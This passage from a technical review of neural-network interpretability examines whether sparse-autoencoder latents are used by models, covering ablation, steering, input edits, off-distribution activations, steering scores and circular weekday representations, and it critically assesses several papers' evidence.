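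Hindupur and colleagues also trained small language models on sentences from an artificial grammar, so they knew the part of speech of every word. A human rater could read these sentences. But the grammar determines only what is in the text, and the model may represent that text with features that nobody specified.

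## Does the model use the concept?

Most synthetic activations don't belong to a working network, so a feature planted in them can't influence an answer. To find out whether a real network uses a concept, researchers have to change something while the network runs and see what else changes.

### Removing a latent, amplifying it, or changing the input

*Removal* subtracts a latent's contribution from the activation. If latent *i* has strength *f*ᵢ(*x*) and direction *d*ᵢ, the edited activation is

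$$x' = x - f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The later layers then continue from *x*′. If the answer changes, those layers depended on something the latent contributed, at least for that input. Which answers change also matters. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) removed single neurons from ResNet-50, an image classifier. One neuron responded most strongly to cats' eyes, and removing it reduced accuracy mainly on feline classes. If accuracy had fallen equally on every class, the model would still have depended on the neuron, but the name "cats' eyes" would have explained little about the neuron's effect.

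A removal that has no effect is harder to interpret. Another part of the network may contain the same information and make up for the loss. An average over many inputs, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' masking tests, can also hide the effect of a latent that matters on only a few.

*Steering* amplifies the latent instead:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,m\,d_i$$

Here *m* is a scale for the latent, such as its highest observed strength, and α sets the steering strength. If adding the "cake" direction makes a language model start writing about cake, that direction can produce such text, but the model may rely on something else when it writes about cake in ordinary use. Steering and editing results also need random controls, since SAEs with largely random directions matched trained ones on causal editing.

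Researchers can test a latent by *changing the input* without modifying the network. They alter one attribute of a photograph, such as the spots on a bird's breast, and check whether the latent for spots responds. This tests whether the input affects the latent, while removal and steering test whether the latent affects the output. A latent could respond perfectly to spots and still have no influence on the network's answer.

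Ji and colleagues checked neuron names by changing the input. They cropped the 20 images that most strongly activated a neuron to the relevant region and clustered the crops, using the silhouette score to choose the number of clusters. They then used CLIP to pick names for each cluster and an image generator to make new pictures from each name. For each name, they measured the activation rate, which is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of real photographs do. For one neuron, the name "small round beards" had an activation rate of 26% and "curly dense coat" had a rate of 98%, although both names came from the images that activated it most strongly.

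On ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of this gap arises because Ji and colleagues discarded names with below-average rates before computing the average. Without that step the average was 73%, which is still a clear improvement. Leaving out the clustering lowered the full method's average from 86% to 82%. The silhouette score therefore seems somewhat useful as a first step when a later test can catch bad names.

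### Activations that no input would produce

The main doubt about removal and steering is that the edited activation may be unlike any the network normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc. Combining the horizontal coordinate of an activation at the right-hand edge with the vertical coordinate of one at the top edge gives a point 1.41 times as far from the centre as the edge, where no natural activation lies.

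They found the same problem in real language models with three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions, and swapping part of one activation for the matching part of another. In each case, the edited activations differed more from natural activations than two samples of natural activations differed from each other.

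An unnatural activation is often harmless, because moving along a direction that later layers ignore can't affect the answer. But it can also switch on parts of the network that stay off for ordinary inputs. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network to show how. It adds up the values of three units and assigns an input to class A if the total is above zero. Each class has two natural inputs. The intervention is meant to turn B inputs into A inputs by adding the average A activation minus the average B activation.

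| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input after the edit | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input after the edit | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both edited inputs count as class A, but the first gets its entire total from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input. A researcher who saw only the answers would conclude that the edit had found the network's normal way of recognising class A, which is wrong for the first input. Grant and colleagues also show that an edit can seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so testing a few contexts isn't enough.

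One safeguard is to reject edits that produce activations too far from natural ones. Liu and Chen (2026) tested this safeguard in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted extra pathways in four language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. These pathways are inactive on every test prompt, but an edit can activate them. Turning the pathways off showed which successful edits had depended on them. Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million edits on two tasks, choosing between "is" and "are" and between "he" and "she".

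Distance from natural activations, another internal criterion that is easy to compute and sounds reasonable, was a poor guide when checked against known answers. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest natural activation picked out the wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. Values below 0.5 are worse than chance, so the edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than the ones that worked properly. On the verb task, the AUROC never exceeded 0.62.

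Liu and Chen got better results from a test on neurons later in the network. They recorded the range of values that each of these neurons takes in natural runs with the same answer. They then repeated the edit while holding every neuron within its range, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test identified wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version helped in most of these cases.

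The same test suggests the problem is rare in models without planted pathways. In ordinary GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits depended on out-of-range neurons. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, at about 30% for one kind of edit on the verb task. For that edit, Liu and Chen excluded the direction the model normally seems to use, then had an algorithm search for another direction that changed the answer. The risk therefore seems highest when someone optimises an edit for its effect. Liu and Chen tested swapped activations and learned directions rather than SAE latents, so nobody knows how often removing or amplifying a latent has this problem.

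### Readable SAEs and SAEs that steer well

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested on whole SAEs whether latents that people can understand are also good for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five types of SAE and six levels of sparsity, and gave each SAE two scores.

The interpretability score is a language model's accuracy on a detection test with 14 passages for each of 100 latents. Ten of the 14 passages are random, and most random passages don't activate a given latent. A judge that always answered "inactive" would therefore score about 71%, so even a high score can be weak evidence for the description.

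For the steering score, Wang and colleagues amplified each latent while the model responded to an instruction. A language model then rated the response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the latent's concept (*C*), whether it was relevant to the instruction (*I*) and whether it was fluent (*F*). The three ratings combine into a harmonic mean:

$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

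Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. A latent that makes the model mention cake in every sentence therefore scores 0 if the text becomes unreadable.

Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of SAE pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. If there are few ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. Tau was highest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and slightly negative for the two least sparse groups. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, tau averaged 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero.

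Even this weak agreement could be partly artificial. The steering judge checks for the concept given in the latent's description, which a language model wrote for the interpretability test, so a wrong description can lower both scores. The study also relates steering to a language model's predictions, not to human ratings, which might give a different result. Finally, it compares averages over whole SAEs, so tau can't show whether the most readable latents within one SAE steer better than the others.

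### A label-free measure of effect

Most latents steered badly, so Wang and colleagues looked for a quick way to find the ones that work. Their selection score measures how much amplifying a latent changes the model's confidence in its next token. They first define

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_{(j)}$$

where *p*₍₁₎, *p*₍₂₎ and so on are the probabilities of the next token, from largest to smallest. They call this token confidence, though a lower value means a more confident model. The selection score is the difference that the latent makes:

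$$\Delta C_k = C_k(p_{\text{edited}}) - C_k(p_{\text{original}})$$

Wang and colleagues used *k* = 1, so only the most likely token counts. They had the model continue the phrase "From my experience," with and without one latent amplified tenfold. If the top token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6, *C*₁ falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. They selected latents with large changes in either direction.

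Selection raised the average steering score for all three models and also beat an earlier method based on a latent's effect on the output:

| Model | No selection | Earlier method | Change in token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

The maximum is 2, so steering still worked poorly on average. Some of the gain is probably luck, because Wang and colleagues tried several cut-offs for each SAE and kept the one whose latents steered best. Some subsets contained only one to five latents, and the best of several small groups tends to look better than it is.

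The selection score is a good example of a label-free criterion for use, because it measures an effect on the model's output and requires no labels, descriptions or ratings. But it contains no information about meaning. A latent that raises the probability of "Paris" to nearly 1 can get the same score as one that does this for a stray bracket. The score can also miss a large effect. If amplifying a latent changes the top token, but the new token has the same probability as the old one, say 0.3, the score is zero. And because the test uses one short phrase, it can miss latents that matter only in other contexts.

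After selection, the link with interpretability disappeared (tau = −0.069, confidence interval −0.20 to 0.07). Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the latents that steer most effectively. Their calculation doesn't quite show this, because it compares each SAE's original interpretability score with the percentage by which selection improved its steering. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40. The second SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100%, compared with 200% for the first. A more direct test would compare the interpretability of the selected latents with how well they steer.

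### Latents that match a label but ignore the attribute

Human labels can also be a poor guide to what a latent responds to. Klotz and colleagues used their matching score to link latents to labelled attributes, then tested the matched latents on pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For example, an image editor changed a bird's breast from solid to spotted while keeping its pose and background. In a second set, the editor removed one type of object, such as an umbrella, from an everyday scene. The researchers used a classifier and manual checks to discard failed edits.

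Their perturbation score counts how often the matched latents switch on or off as they should. For the attribute that the editor added, Δ_add is the share of images on which at least one matched latent fires after the edit, minus the share before it. For the attribute that the editor removed, Δ_rem is the same difference for that attribute's latents. The score is

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

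Suppose the "spotted" latent fires on 20% of the birds before the edit and 70% after it, while the "solid" latent drops from 80% to 50%. The score is 0.5 − (−0.3), or 0.8. If the edit changes neither rate, the score is 0.

For TopK SAEs trained on bird photographs, the match with human labels, corrected for chance, improved up to 2,048 latents, but the perturbation score peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. Larger SAEs thus contained latents that matched the labels better but responded less when the attribute changed. On everyday scenes, the perturbation score also fell in the larger TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, while the match with labels held steady or improved.

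A likely reason is that attributes occur together. A species with a spotted breast also has a characteristic beak, shape and colour. A latent that responds to the species will match the label "spotted breast" well in ordinary photographs, yet keep firing after the editor has removed the spots. An SAE with more latents is more likely to contain one like this. The edited birds may also look unusual to CLIP, since they are familiar species with unfamiliar markings. That could lower all the scores, but it doesn't easily explain why larger SAEs do worse on the same images.

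On birds, scores on the two tests were positively correlated across all the SAEs, and they rose and fell together for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. On everyday scenes, the correlation was close to zero when up to three latents could represent an attribute together, and negative when only one could. Each correlation comes from 24 SAEs, so a value near zero is compatible with a moderate positive or negative relationship. Klotz and colleagues recommend reporting both scores. Even a good perturbation score shows only that a latent responds to an attribute, since the experiment doesn't test whether CLIP's output depends on the latent.

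### Stable effects from unstable latents

Individual latents often don't reappear when someone retrains an SAE, but their effects might. *PhysSAE* makes this claim for networks that solve physics equations, where latents matched poorly across SAE seeds. Each network takes a position and a time and returns a physical quantity, such as temperature. The researchers removed a latent from the last hidden layer and mapped where in space and time the output changed.

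The paper measures localisation as the share of the map that contains 80% of the total change. The average was 32% for SAE latents, compared with 59% for the main directions of variation from principal component analysis. The paper reports that localisation stayed stable even though the latents didn't reproduce, and concludes that localisation is a property of the physics network rather than of any one SAE.

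The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. After the last hidden layer, the network only computes a weighted sum, so removing latent *k* changes the output by

$$\Delta u = z_k\,(W_{\text{out}}\,d_k)$$

where *z*ₖ is the latent's strength at that point and the term in brackets is the same everywhere. The map of the effect always has the same shape as the map of where the latent fires. A small footprint therefore means that the latent fires in a small region, which sparse training encourages in any SAE. It doesn't show that the network has a separate mechanism there.

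Another problem is that the stability result compares physics networks trained with different seeds, not different SAEs trained on the same network. The removal tests used only one of the three SAEs trained on each network. The text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the main results list spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. By the paper's own definition, latents chosen for their match with a physical concept had more concentrated effects than similar random controls in only two equations, and the differences there were tiny.

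SAEs with different latents may still produce similar effects. This is plausible because Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents occupy a similar region in every run. *PhysSAE* already trained three SAEs on the same network, and comparing their effect maps would test this.

### Weekdays in a circle

In the most encouraging case, label-free scores gave high ranks to structures that later turned out to matter in other models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need two dimensions. Days of the week are a natural candidate because Monday follows Sunday, so a circle represents them better than a line.

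An SAE could describe a circle with two latents, but both would have to be active for most of the days. Training favours few active latents, so the SAE tends to learn many latents with similar directions, each covering part of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped latents with similar directions. They rebuilt the activations from each group's latents alone, projected the result onto a plane and computed two indices.

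The separability index tests whether the plane contains two independent concepts, such as latitude and longitude. It rotates the points and finds the angle at which one coordinate *a* gives the least information about the other coordinate *b*:

$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b)$$

If some rotation makes the coordinates independent, *S* is 0. On a circle, knowing one coordinate always narrows the other down to two values, so *S* stays high.

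The mixture index tests whether the plane contains concepts that never occur together. It finds the straight, narrow band that contains the largest share of the points **f**:

$$M = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Bigl(|v \cdot \mathbf{f} + c| < 0.1\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot \mathbf{f} + c)^2]}\Bigr)$$

Two concepts that never occur together form a cross. A band along one arm contains all of that arm's points, which is half the total if both arms have the same number of points. For points spread evenly around a circle, the best-placed band contains only about a fifth of them. A concept that needs two dimensions should therefore have a high *S* and a low *M*, so Engels and colleagues ranked the groups by *S*(1 − *M*).

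The indices ranked the circles for weekdays, months and years 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups of latents from GPT-2. Engels and colleagues had already found these circles by looking at plots, but someone who started with the ranking would have found all three by checking 28 groups instead of 1,000. Combining the indices differently moved the months down to 105th. Engels and colleagues also could not tell whether other high-ranking groups were meaningless or just hard to interpret.

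To test whether models use such circles, they gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". In the activation for "Monday", they moved the point on the circle to another day's position and replaced everything outside the circle with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day. Grant and colleagues' doubt applies here, because an activation made up largely of averages is unnatural. But the full replacement uses an activation the model produced itself, and its similar effect makes a hidden pathway less likely.

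Engels and colleagues used labelled prompts to find the circle for this test. They then repeated the test in Mistral with the plane that clustering had found without labels, using labels only to place the days within it. At layer 8, the substituted day's answer led the original answer by an average of 2.01 in the model's raw scores, somewhat less than the 2.58 for the labelled circle. But when they applied both layer 8 circles to layer 6, the one from clustering still gave a lead of 2.32, while the labelled one had almost no effect. In this case, the label-free method may have found the more robust structure.

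GPT-2 shows why the intervention was necessary. It has the circles, and the indices ranked them highly, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. Guessing a day or month at random would get about 7 and 12 right. The indices detect the shape of a concept, which can exist in a model whether or not the model uses it for this task.

### Examples of the four combinations

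The clearest examples are concepts that people understand, partly because researchers usually report the latents they can name. Wang and colleagues' data may include latents with a large effect and no clear meaning, but their paper gives no individual examples. The closest documented case is the AlphaZero concept whose puzzles Schut and colleagues struggled to describe. The best candidate for the fourth combination is neuron 144 in Ji and colleagues' paper, because the images that activate it most strongly have no consistent pattern.

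| Combination | Best documented example | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable and used | The cats' eyes neuron in ResNet-50; the weekday circle in Mistral 7B | How far the edited activations resemble natural ones |
| Understandable but not used | The weekday circle in GPT-2, which fails at weekday arithmetic | GPT-2 may use the circle for something else |
| Used but not understandable | The AlphaZero concept that was hard to describe | The evidence of use is indirect, and people may learn to understand the concept |
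| Neither understandable nor used | Neuron 144 | Ji and colleagues do not report the effect of removing it |
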